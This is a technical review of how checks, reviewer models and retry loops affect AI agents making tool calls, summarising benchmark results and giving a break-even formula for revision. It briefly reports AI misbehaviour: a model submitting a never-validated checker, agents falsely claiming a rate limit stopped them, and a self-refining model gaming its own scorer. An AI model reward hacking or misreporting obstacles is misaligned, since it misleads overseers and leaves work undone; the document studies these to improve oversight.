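*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write programs that judge solutions. For each of 222 tasks, a model received the instructions and the environment and wrote such a program. The researchers then ran the program on hidden valid and invalid solutions, of which there were 4,993 across all tasks. The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

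Of 19 models tested in the same agent framework, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. All the models were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79–96%) than at accepting valid ones (21–70%).

In the records of nine models, programs that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 88–96% of wrong rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the 222 programs rejected every solution.

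GPT-6 Astra wrote one of these programs to check a τ²-bench banking task in which a customer applies for a new credit card. To catch unrelated changes, the model included a list of permitted tools, but it left out a harmless one that looks up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the program rejected all nine. The model had tested the program on its own solution, which did not include the lookup, and the test failed because the model had used up its allowance of test runs. It then submitted the program, which had never accepted a complete solution.

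These scores don't translate directly to a customer-service pipeline. A VerifierBench program judges complete solutions to one task, whereas a refund rule judges one type of call for thousands of customers, so the rule is worth a human review. But the failure resembles that of the rule that blocked the authentication tools. A rule that refuses every refund would pass any test made up only of bad calls. A rule's author needs to confirm that it also accepts good calls, including some that reach the goal in an unusual way.

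Recorded conversations are a convenient source of tool calls for testing these checks. In *Think Before You Act*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote policy checks for the airline tasks, then reviewed which recorded calls its code had flagged and fixed the bugs it found. On tasks set aside for testing, this single round of fixes reduced the share of correct mutating calls that were wrongly flagged from 11.3% to 1.4%.

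### SPARC and its small gain

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, one of ten components that IBM researchers released for developers to add to existing agents. Before a tool runs, code checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema. Language models then judge whether the tool suits the request, whether the conversation supports the argument values and whether the agent has skipped a necessary step. A further check converts dates, currencies and other formats. If SPARC rejects the call, the agent receives the type of fault, the evidence and a suggested correction, and tries again.

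In the sample code in ALTK's *SPARC* documentation, a user asks for an email to team@company.com, but the agent's call is addressed to teams@company.com. The call passes the format check because the schema only requires the address to be text. This leaves a judge to notice the extra letter, although a program could also catch it by searching the conversation for the address in the call.

The researchers tested SPARC on τ-bench's airline tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both agent and judge. Pass^1 rose from 0.470 to 0.485 and pass^4 from 0.260 to 0.300. ALTK's advertised 15% improvement in pass^k matches the relative rise in pass^4.

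These changes are tiny in absolute terms. The figures are consistent with four runs of each of 50 tasks, which would mean 97 successful runs instead of 94, and 15 tasks solved in all four runs instead of 13. Yu and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each, and their gain of 8.4 points in pass^1 had a 95% interval from −1.2 to +18.0. If SPARC's results are similarly noisy, its gain of 1.5 points in pass^1 could easily be luck, and the true effect could even be slightly negative. The two extra tasks in pass^4 could also be luck.

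ALTK's other results are also positive but add little evidence. Pass^1 also rose by one to two points with GPT-4o mini and in two tests of Mistral Large. If SPARC had no effect, pass^1 would still rise in all four tests about once in 16 tries. The largest reported increase, 300% in pass^4 for GPT-4o mini, would be an increase from one task to four.

The test also used the original airline tasks, which have faulty answer keys. The experiment switched on the schema checks and the model judges together, so it can't show which of them helped.

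### Code first, then a model

*Think Before You Act* tested code checks and model checks separately. Its system, JevAct, uses both before actions that change data. Code looks for policy violations in the tool results. For yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation, a model called Kev estimates the probability of "yes" instead of generating text. The answer counts as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. If either check finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and can revise the call up to twice.

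With GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model, as the agent and one run of each airline task, the results were:

| Check before mutating actions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every call sent back once, whether right or wrong | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72% |

The code checks produced most of the gain. Each task counts for two percentage points, so the last two rows differ by only two tasks, which may be noise. The second row suggests that the benefit came from picking out the right calls and not just from a second attempt. But with gpt-oss-120b, sending every call back once helped as much as the full check.

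A sensible pipeline first checks the call against the tool's schema, then looks up whether the files, orders or bookings in the call exist, and then checks the policy's preconditions. Only calls that pass all three checks go to a model for a trust score. The early checks are fast, and a call to a tool that doesn't exist needs no further judgement. If code finds a definite fault, a high trust score shouldn't override it.

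The model can then focus on what code hasn't checked, mainly whether the customer asked for this action and understood what they were agreeing to. *Gecko* (2026), for example, tells its model validator to skip type checks because code has already done them. Code can also prepare the evidence. JevAct labels each date with how far it is from the current time and ranks lists of prices, so Kev doesn't have to calculate.

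The designer also has to decide what happens when a check fails to produce a result. In JevAct, if a check crashes, it is treated as having found no violation. Yu and colleagues' preconditions block the call if the necessary fact is missing. Blocking is the better default for a refund, since the agent can usually look up the missing record and try again. For a lookup that changes nothing, letting the call through is simpler.

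## What the model is told when it tries again

When a check rejects a message, the program usually has the agent's model generate another. It can resend the same input, either unchanged or with a general warning that something was wrong. It can also add the rejected message and a specific criticism, as Cleanlab's retry prompt does. Another option is to generate several candidate messages and have a judge pick one.

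### Unlucky draws and repeated mistakes

Sampling again works well only when the model's errors are occasional. If the model writes the wrong booking code in one attempt out of five, a second attempt is right 80% of the time, but if it has misread the policy and goes wrong in 19 attempts out of 20, a second attempt is right only 5% of the time. Picking from several candidates has the same weakness, because a judge can't pick a right answer when every candidate is wrong.

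Resampling also needs a temperature above 0. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 simulated office tasks at temperature 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token. When the program deleted each failed call and let the model retry from the earlier context, 80% of failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the failed call and its error message stayed in the context, that share was 31%.

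A criticism changes the model's input, so a correct one can fix a mistake that the model would otherwise make every time. An incorrect one can make the model abandon a good message. A warning that doesn't identify the mistake also changes the input, but the model still has to find the mistake.

*RefineBench* (2025) distinguishes self-refinement, where a model must find its own faults, from guided refinement, where the request lists the checklist items that the answer missed. *Seq@K* (2026) summarizes the results as little improvement from self-refinement and near-maximum scores for frontier models given targeted feedback. The guided result is roughly the upper limit of what feedback can achieve, because the checklist already defined a good answer. A reviewer in a live pipeline has to work out what is wrong without a checklist.

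### Feedback against picking a candidate

Ta and colleagues at Apple compared criticism with choosing among candidates. Their agent used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at temperature 0, and a reviewer model received each tool call before it ran.

In progressive feedback, the reviewer approves the message or criticises it. The program adds any criticism to the conversation as a system message and asks GPT-4o again, for up to five rounds in the τ²-bench tests. In selection, GPT-4o writes five candidates at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, and the reviewer picks one. In grading, the reviewer scores each candidate from 0 to 1, and the program uses the one with the highest score.

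Each mechanism ran with two reviewer prompts. The generic prompt asks only whether the response is correct in context. The specific prompt, written for τ²-bench, also tells the reviewer to check the policy, the preconditions for each action and whether the agent's statements match the tool results. GPT-4o was the reviewer throughout, and the success rates are averages over three runs:

| Mechanism | Reviewer prompt | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
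|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Feedback | Generic | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Feedback | Specific | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Selection | Generic | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Selection | Specific | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Grading | Generic | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Grading | Specific | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

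Feedback with the generic prompt raised the average by 7.1 points. The whole gain came from telecom, where the agent succeeded in about 78 more of 342 runs, far too many to be chance. It succeeded in about two fewer of 150 runs in airline and one fewer of 342 in retail, so feedback made no visible difference in the two domains most like an ordinary service desk.

Ta and colleagues don't explain why telecom benefited. It may have benefited because telecom agents often try to do things that only the customer can do, which a reviewer can correct in a sentence. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, the program blocked 551 invalid calls on τ²-bench, and nearly all came from telecom agents calling tools on the customer's phone. Those agents ran on Qwen models, though, and GPT-4o may fail differently.

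Feedback's lead over the other mechanisms also depends on the telecom tasks. Selection and grading scored higher than feedback on airline tasks, and grading scored highest on retail, but these differences are small. The best airline result, 48.0%, represents only nine more successful runs than with no reviewer.

The specific prompt lowered the average for feedback by 2.9 points but raised it for selection by 5.2 and for grading by 2.8. A longer list of things to check may produce more objections. Each objection forces a rewrite with feedback but only affects the ranking with selection or grading.

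### The reviewer that asks for results too soon

Ta and colleagues sorted the τ²-bench failures into five types. The reported figures are shares of all failures, and there were fewer failures with the reviewer, so a type can gain share without becoming more common. The last two columns convert the shares to percentages of all conversations, assuming that they describe the best configuration:

| Type of error | Share of failures, no reviewer | Share of failures, reviewer | Share of conversations, no reviewer | Share of conversations, reviewer |
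|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a policy constraint | 31% | 18% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Missing context | 24% | 15% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 16% | 18% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Too much text | 10% | 27% | 5.1% | 11.9% |

The reviewer halved the policy errors. In one airline example, the agent tried to book a flight without checking for free seats, and the reviewer pointed out the missing step. The reviewer had almost no effect on wrong tools and arguments, and failures from too much text more than doubled.

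The extra text probably comes from treating a bare tool call as an unfinished answer, as GPT-4o also did on BFCL. The generic prompt asks the reviewer to judge a "response" and doesn't mention that the program is holding the call back. The agent can't supply the result of a call that hasn't run, so it can only add explanations or, worse, invent an outcome.

Any reviewer that sees calls before they run needs the instruction that cut redundant rounds on BFCL from 23% to 8%. Redundant rounds became a problem again on τ²-bench, where some messages should contain text and others shouldn't.

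Some scepticism is useful, though, when the model should make no call. In BFCL's irrelevance category, which tests such cases, the generic reviewer prompt raised accuracy from 84.9% without a reviewer to 89.6%. A revised prompt that told the reviewer to read charitably and accept sensible defaults scored 84.6%.

A reviewer that objects readily stops needless calls but also some necessary ones. On a second set of BFCL requests, contributed by users, the generic prompt raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.2% on requests that no function fit, but lowered it from 79.2% to 77.5% on requests that some function did fit.

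The irrelevance score on the first set barely changed with selection and grading, reaching at most 85.8%. This makes sense if all five candidates usually contained a call.

### Choosing and instructing the reviewer

In a separate BFCL experiment, Ta and colleagues measured the reviewer's helpfulness (the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects) and harmfulness (the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong).

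| Reviewer | Prompt | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Generic | 30.2% | 14.2% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | Revised | 34.9% | 12.9% | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | Revised | 36.8% | 11.7% | 3.1 |

Whether accuracy rises depends on both the ratio and how often the agent is right to begin with. Ta and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering, make better reviewers. But the revised prompt improved the ratio more than the new model did, and o3-mini's lead in accuracy was under one point. GPT-4o with the revised prompt scored 90.4% on irrelevance in this experiment and 84.6% in the main one, an unexplained gap much larger than the difference between the two reviewers.

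A method called GEPA also automated the prompt writing by having a model study the reviewer's mistakes and rewrite its instructions. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, the instructions grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on relevance and from 87.6% to 90.4% on irrelevance.

Some of the new rules look like conventions of the benchmark, such as writing 3% as 0.03 and treating thresholds as inclusive. On the user-contributed requests, the irrelevance score improved again, but the relevance score fell to 78.5%, slightly below the score without a reviewer. A company using this method would need examples of its own reviewer's mistakes.

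Ta and colleagues tested only GPT-4o as the agent, and it is now an old model. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used newer agents in *Knowing When to Intervene*. GPT-6 Luna reviewed a random selection of the calls that GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 made on τ-bench's retail tasks. Review raised GPT-5 nano's success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had an average effect close to zero.

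This reviewer could replace a call itself or ask the customer for missing information, so it didn't have to explain the fault to the agent. That avoids the risk of the agent misunderstanding the criticism, but the gain can't be credited to feedback because a stronger model was doing part of the smaller model's work.

### Revision without outside feedback

A program can also ask the model to reconsider without giving it any new facts. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, using puzzles, exam questions and word games. Each model saw its own answer again and either revised it directly or wrote a critique first. The prompts did not indicate whether the answer was right.

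The table compares two of their tests, with rates calculated from the published results. In the logic puzzles, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. The multiple-choice questions came from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model | Logic puzzles: recovery | Logic puzzles: harm | Multiple choice: recovery | Multiple choice: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
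| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

A solution to one of these logic puzzles is easy to check, like a finished Sudoku. Answers to multiple-choice questions are often harder to check, and some models gave up more than a third of their right answers. On 200 harder exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 17 of its 22 right answers and correctly answered 22 questions it had previously missed. That looks more like guessing again than finding errors.

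Two language models rated how easy it was to verify answers to each of 23 types of BBEH task. Types rated easier to verify gained more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision raised scores by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other models changed between 38% and 85% of their clues and scored higher after revision. A model that rewrites nearly everything it is asked to reconsider is probably treating the request as an instruction to change something.

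None of these tasks involved tool calls. In customer service, the closest match to the logic puzzles is a rule with explicit conditions, which is often better handled by code. Revision without feedback is riskier for judgements such as whether a customer's vague "fine" was a confirmation.

Revision also requires extra model calls, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with using the same amount of computing to draw more samples. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes that comparison. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting in Self-Refine take seven model calls, so a fair comparison lets the alternative draw more independent answers and return the most common one. With the same number of tokens, repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) likewise found that small code models did better by resampling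 blindly than by repairing their programs.

Retrying sometimes works better than parallel sampling. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026) had six models write database queries. With the same budget, parallel sampling gave results 10–11% worse than a loop that retried failed queries. The loop received real error messages from the database, which a model that only rereads its own work doesn't get.

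### How much to say

Prokopiou and colleagues also compared the database's raw error messages with hints that a model wrote after checking the query against the database's structure. Exact matches rose only from 19.9% with the raw errors to 20.9% with the hints. Most of the benefit came from noticing the failure and trying again. This pattern may not hold for a wrong refund, which raises no error.

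*LEANGUARD* compared a bare refusal with a detailed one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five Qwen models, the detailed refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases with the detailed refusal, compared with 5.5% with the bare one.

Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. It fell for the largest model, which solved 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal run. The wording can't have caused 35 of those losses, because the agent with explanations never received a refusal in those tasks.

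Long advice can do harm. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents tasks in GitLab, a code management service, and made some tool calls fail. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral message to take one more turn or a list of unfinished steps and instructions, ending with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message and 124 with the advice. In 20 pairs of runs, only the run with the neutral message succeeded. Each time, the agent with the advice made no further tool calls and reported that a rate limit had stopped it, although the limit lasted only one or five seconds. The closing sentence is an obvious possible cause, but Gupta's follow-up tests could not isolate its effect.

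The weakness also appears in a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate experiment, the advice did worse in 17 of 215 paired runs and better in none. Agents given a revised version, which included facts from the execution record along with the next step, reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, against 142 with neutral feedback. That test can't show how much of the gain came from the facts and how much from the advice.

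An explanation from the agent's own model may be worse than no explanation, because a specific criticism of a correct action gives the model more reasons to abandon it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small critic model to flag actions as agents answered questions. The program let each flagged action run and then added a message. MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64.0% of tasks without the critic, 36.7% with a generic warning and 24.7% when the model wrote a specific explanation of its own supposed mistake. For Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 57.0%, 49.7% and 54.0%.

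Quoting the rejected call may also make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that a failed call in the context made the same call more likely, even with an error message beside it. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Telling the models not to repeat the call barely changed this effect.

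Replacing the quoted call with a short description of the failure removed most of the effect. In the office tasks, this change cut exact repeats from 31% to 16% but did not help the model complete more tasks. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and the study does not establish whether it occurs in the models that run most agents. Describing the fault instead of quoting the whole call is an easy precaution.

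### Two criticisms of one call

Take the earlier example of a customer who wants to cancel a trip to Denver. The agent's call would cancel booking Q7RX41, which is the trip to Boston. A poor reviewer might write:

> This response is incomplete and not trustworthy. It does not show that the cancellation succeeded or tell the customer about the refund. Please provide a more complete answer.

The criticism doesn't mention the wrong code and requires a result that doesn't exist yet. The agent may send the same call again with a note promising a refund. That is worse than the original message, because the customer would get a false promise as well as the wrong cancellation.

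A better message would be:

> The program has not run this call. The customer asked to cancel the trip to Denver, but the booking record lists Q7RX41 as a trip to Boston. Check which booking goes to Denver before you cancel anything.

This version states what happened, gives one fault and names the record that proves it. It doesn't supply the replacement code, so the agent has to check the record and may notice if the reviewer misread it. If a program has already found the right booking with certainty, the message can include it.

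A program can sometimes work out the correction. *LEANGUARD* searched for small changes that would make a rejected call comply with the policy, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls rejected because of an argument, in a median of two milliseconds. The search ran afterwards, so agents never received the corrections. A corrected call would still need checking against the customer's request.

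### When to stop retrying

Each retry is less likely to work than the one before, because the early retries fix most of the easy errors. Suppose that 70% of flagged errors are bad luck, which the model repeats 30% of the time, and the other 30% are misunderstandings, which it repeats 95% of the time. If the program only resamples, the first retry fixes 51% of the errors. The second fixes 33% of those that remain, the third 17% and the fourth 9%. By then nearly all the remaining errors are misunderstandings, and another sample would rarely fix them.

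More attempts also give a wrong message more chances to slip through. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong messages and judges each one independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Real verdicts on similar messages are not independent, so the true figure may be lower. But retrying until a message passes selects for whatever gets past the verifier, as the evasive answer in Cleanlab's tutorial illustrates.

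Published systems mostly set small limits on correction attempts. Prokopiou and colleagues allowed two rounds of correction before running a query and one more if it returned nothing. Vasudev and colleagues allowed three interventions per task, and some agents used all three after an early interruption made them abandon a correct answer. Ta and colleagues allowed two or five rounds but also changed the reviewer, so their results don't show whether the extra three rounds helped. On BFCL, their five-round version averaged 1.33 reviews per request, which suggests that most messages passed the first review.

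One or two retries is a reasonable starting point, and the second should add something the first lacked, such as a fresh lookup or a more specific criticism. The program should stop earlier if the model sends the same call again, even if the formatting differs. It should also stop if the reviewer's new objection contradicts its last one, since the agent can't satisfy both.

If a fact is missing, the next step is to look it up or ask the customer. For example, if the customer could have meant either of two trips, rewording the cancellation won't establish which one.

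## When the new message should replace the old one

After a retry, the program has two messages and can deliver only one. Huang and Mueller's loop keeps whichever scores higher, while the code in Cleanlab's LangGraph tutorial always uses the new one. Which rule works better depends on how often revision fixes wrong messages, how often it makes correct ones wrong, and how many were correct to begin with.

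### Repairs against breakages

Let *a* be the agent's accuracy before revision, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. A share 1 − *a* of the messages is wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of them. The other messages are right, and revision breaks a fraction *h* of those. Messages that stay right or stay wrong make no difference, so, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it,

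change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Revising everything therefore pays only if

*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If an agent is right half the time, replacing its messages helps as long as the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate. At 90% accuracy, the recovery rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate, and at 95%, more than nineteen times, because there are fewer wrong messages to fix and more correct ones that could be made wrong.

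When a model starts with few correct answers, revision can raise the total even if it loses most of them. Stav and colleagues had Mistral Large reconsider its answers to 200 hard exam questions, 19 of which it had answered correctly. It changed 12 of those 19 to wrong answers, a harm rate of 63%, but it also corrected 18 wrong answers and finished with 25 right.

The formula gives repairs and breakages equal weight. If a breakage does three times as much harm as a repair does good, the ratio needed at 90% accuracy rises from 9 to 27. A threefold difference may be realistic for an agent that issues refunds, since a customer who would have waited for a corrected answer may not return a mistaken refund.

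*When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same rule into a test for single drafts. Revision is worthwhile if the expected share of errors in the draft is at least *h* / (*r* + *h*). The researchers asked three open-weight models questions about financial reports and counted the facts each answer had to state. When the models checked and revised every draft with a general instruction, they recovered 8.1% of the facts they had missed (*r*) and damaged 6.7% of those they had right (*h*). At those rates, revision is worthwhile only for drafts that miss at least 45% of the required facts.

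### Two rates that don't fit the reported gain

The formula exposes a problem in the study by Ta and colleagues, whose best reviewer had a recovery rate of 36.8% and a harm rate of 11.7%. Their agent chose the right function call about 91% of the time without a reviewer. At that accuracy, the ratio of the two rates would have to be about 10, and it is 3.1. The expected change is

0.091 × 36.8 − 0.909 × 11.7 ≈ −7.3 points,

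yet the paper reports a gain of 0.9 points, from 90.9% to 91.8%. For requests that no function fits, the same rates imply a loss of 4.4 points, but the reported score rises by 6.1.

The paper also defines the rates in two ways. The abstract describes them as shares of the agent's errors and of its correct responses, which is the reading used above. The metrics section defines both as shares of all test cases, but the figures don't fit that definition either, because a reviewer can't correct 36.8% of all cases when only 9% to 15% of them are wrong.

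The rates may be shares of the cases in which the reviewer intervened, though the paper doesn't say so. Repairs would then outnumber breakages three to one, and the reported gains would follow if the reviewer had intervened in roughly 4% of the cases in one category and 24% in the other. Until someone publishes the underlying counts, the ratio of 3.1 is not a reason to expect a net benefit from a similar reviewer.

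### Revision in 29 models

Zhang measured how often 29 open-weight models repaired wrong answers and broke correct ones. The tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Corr2Cause (judging whether correlations support a causal claim). Each model answered, then saw its answer again with an instruction to reconsider it but no new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

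Four of the results show how the starting accuracy decides the outcome:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
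| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one was far less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

On BoolQ, accuracy fell by less than one point in 12 of the 20 models that got worse, but Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is well below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, which probably explains part of the drop.

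Some of the gains on GSM8K are also suspect. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%, both surprisingly low for school mathematics. The set-up may have limited how much the models could reason before giving their first answers. If so, the second pass let them do reasoning that a normal agent does the first time.

Zhang also tested five instructions on 11 models, using BoolQ and the same initial answers each time. A neutral instruction told the model to double-check and to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forcefully an instruction urged a switch, the more the answers changed from right to wrong outnumbered those changed from wrong to right.

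Stav and colleagues got better results from revision with five models, most of them commercial. Revision lowered the score in only 4 of 35 combinations of model and test. But the initial scores on many of those tests were low, and the formula predicts that revision will usually help in such cases. An agent that already gets most messages right is closer to Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ.

### Deciding before or after the rewrite

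A program can decide whether to use a revision before or after generating it. Zhang calls the first method a gate, which looks at the original answer and decides whether to revise it, and the second an acceptance policy, which generates the revision and then chooses between the two. A gate avoids unnecessary rewrites but has to predict how a rewrite would turn out, while an acceptance policy can compare the actual messages, but only after the program has generated both. Cleanlab's pipeline uses both methods, with a threshold as the gate and a comparison of scores as the acceptance policy.

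Zhang trained gates on features such as the model's confidence in its first answer and the answer's format. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the gate. The revisions the gate allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct ones wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 43.0% when it revised every answer and 43.6% with the gate, so nearly all of the gain came from revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate.

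These comparisons show why a pipeline with a gate should be measured against both the original agent and constant revision. The gate beats the original agent if it lets through more repairs than breakages, but it beats constant revision only if it blocks more breakages than repairs. The gate results are less certain than the counts of repairs and breakages, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the gate had been tested on examples held out from its training.

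Guo and colleagues built a gate from the break-even rule. Their system, Calibrated Answer Repair, estimates the recovery and harm rates on labelled questions, predicts how much of a new draft is wrong, and leaves the draft alone if the prediction is below the break-even point. Otherwise it gives the model the relation to check and where to look, and permits only an addition or a local correction. It recovered 14.6% of missed facts and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, compared with 8.1% and 6.7% for general revision. Not all of this improvement comes from the gate, because the limit on edits also prevents damage. Even among the drafts the gate sent for repair, only 35% ended up with a different answer.

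Acceptance rules matter more when a program revises repeatedly. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a pipeline kept every rewrite, and the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Results improved when a judge could keep the old answer. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a similar "propose-then-accept" rule for mathematical proofs. A model compares the old and new proofs and the errors each produces, because a series of bad revisions can lead the search away from a nearly correct proof.

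A rule can also be so cautious that revision achieves nothing. Zhang told Olmo-3-7B to act as a verifier on GSM8K and to keep each answer unless it could name a concrete contradiction. Across 1,319 problems, the model never corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages, of which 50 are wrong. The scorer flags 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Retrying fixes 40% of the flagged wrong messages and breaks 10% of the flagged right ones, so on average it fixes 12 messages and breaks 9.5.

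Without the scorer, the program would have to revise all 1,000 messages. At the same rates it would repair 20 and break 95, leaving the agent with 75 fewer right messages. Flagging helps because it concentrates the errors. Only 76% of the flagged messages are right, so the ratio needed falls from 19 to 3.2, and the actual ratio is 4. Replacing every flagged message therefore gains

12 − 9.5 = 2.5 messages.

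Now suppose the program compares the two messages and that this comparison accepts 80% of the repairs and 30% of the breakages. The gain becomes

0.8 × 12 − 0.3 × 9.5 = 6.75 messages.

The comparison loses 2.4 repairs but prevents 6.65 breakages. Accuracy rises from 95.0% to about 95.7%, and a perfect comparison would raise it to 96.2%. If the comparison also let through 80% of the breakages, the net gain would be only 2.0 repairs, which is worse than replacing every flagged message.

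Gains this small are hard to measure because the numbers of repairs and breakages vary by chance. The net result of always replacing would typically differ by four or five messages from one batch of 1,000 to the next, so an operator could easily mistake a harmful rule for a helpful one, or the reverse.

It is more efficient to save both messages whenever the program retries and have people label a sample of the pairs. This gives the recovery and harm rates and shows how many repairs and breakages the comparison accepts. To learn whether a replacement also helps the rest of the conversation, the operator can randomise whether to use it. Sawarni and colleagues randomly chose whether to review each proposed tool call or run it directly, then compared how often the task succeeded. The same design would work for replacements, as long as the program never runs a call it has flagged as harmful.

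### When the scorer and the agent make the same mistake

The comparison in the example works because the scorer gives most repairs a higher score than the errors they replace. It can't do this when it shares the agent's error, and it may even give the correct replacement a lower score.

Such errors can fool many judges at once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed verdicts from eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

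Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Iyengar used the majority of nine verdicts instead of one randomly chosen judge's verdict, the acceptance rate on MATH-500 rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so an accepted answer became slightly less likely to be right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. There, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

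Selecting by score also favours whatever the scorer overrates, which may include long explanations or confident wording. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), the same language model edited essays and scored them, using the criteria given to human raters. Over repeated revisions, the model's scores and the human ratings could diverge, even though nobody had told the model to exploit the scorer.

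Choosing the answer with the highest score can be less accurate than choosing one that a judge accepts. Iyengar tested a rule that submits the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers. On MATH-500, the rule was right on 86–93% of problems, compared with about 81% for judges' verdicts. But on GPQA it was right on about 43%, compared with 46–49% for choosing among the answers that a single judge accepted.

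### Choosing between two messages in one conversation

Developers usually test a scorer on messages from many different conversations. To compare an old message with a new one, the scorer must have the narrower ability to tell apart two messages that answer the same input.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat replies to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the replies were good or all were poor, and that agreement doesn't help in choosing between those replies. Choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest out of four captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

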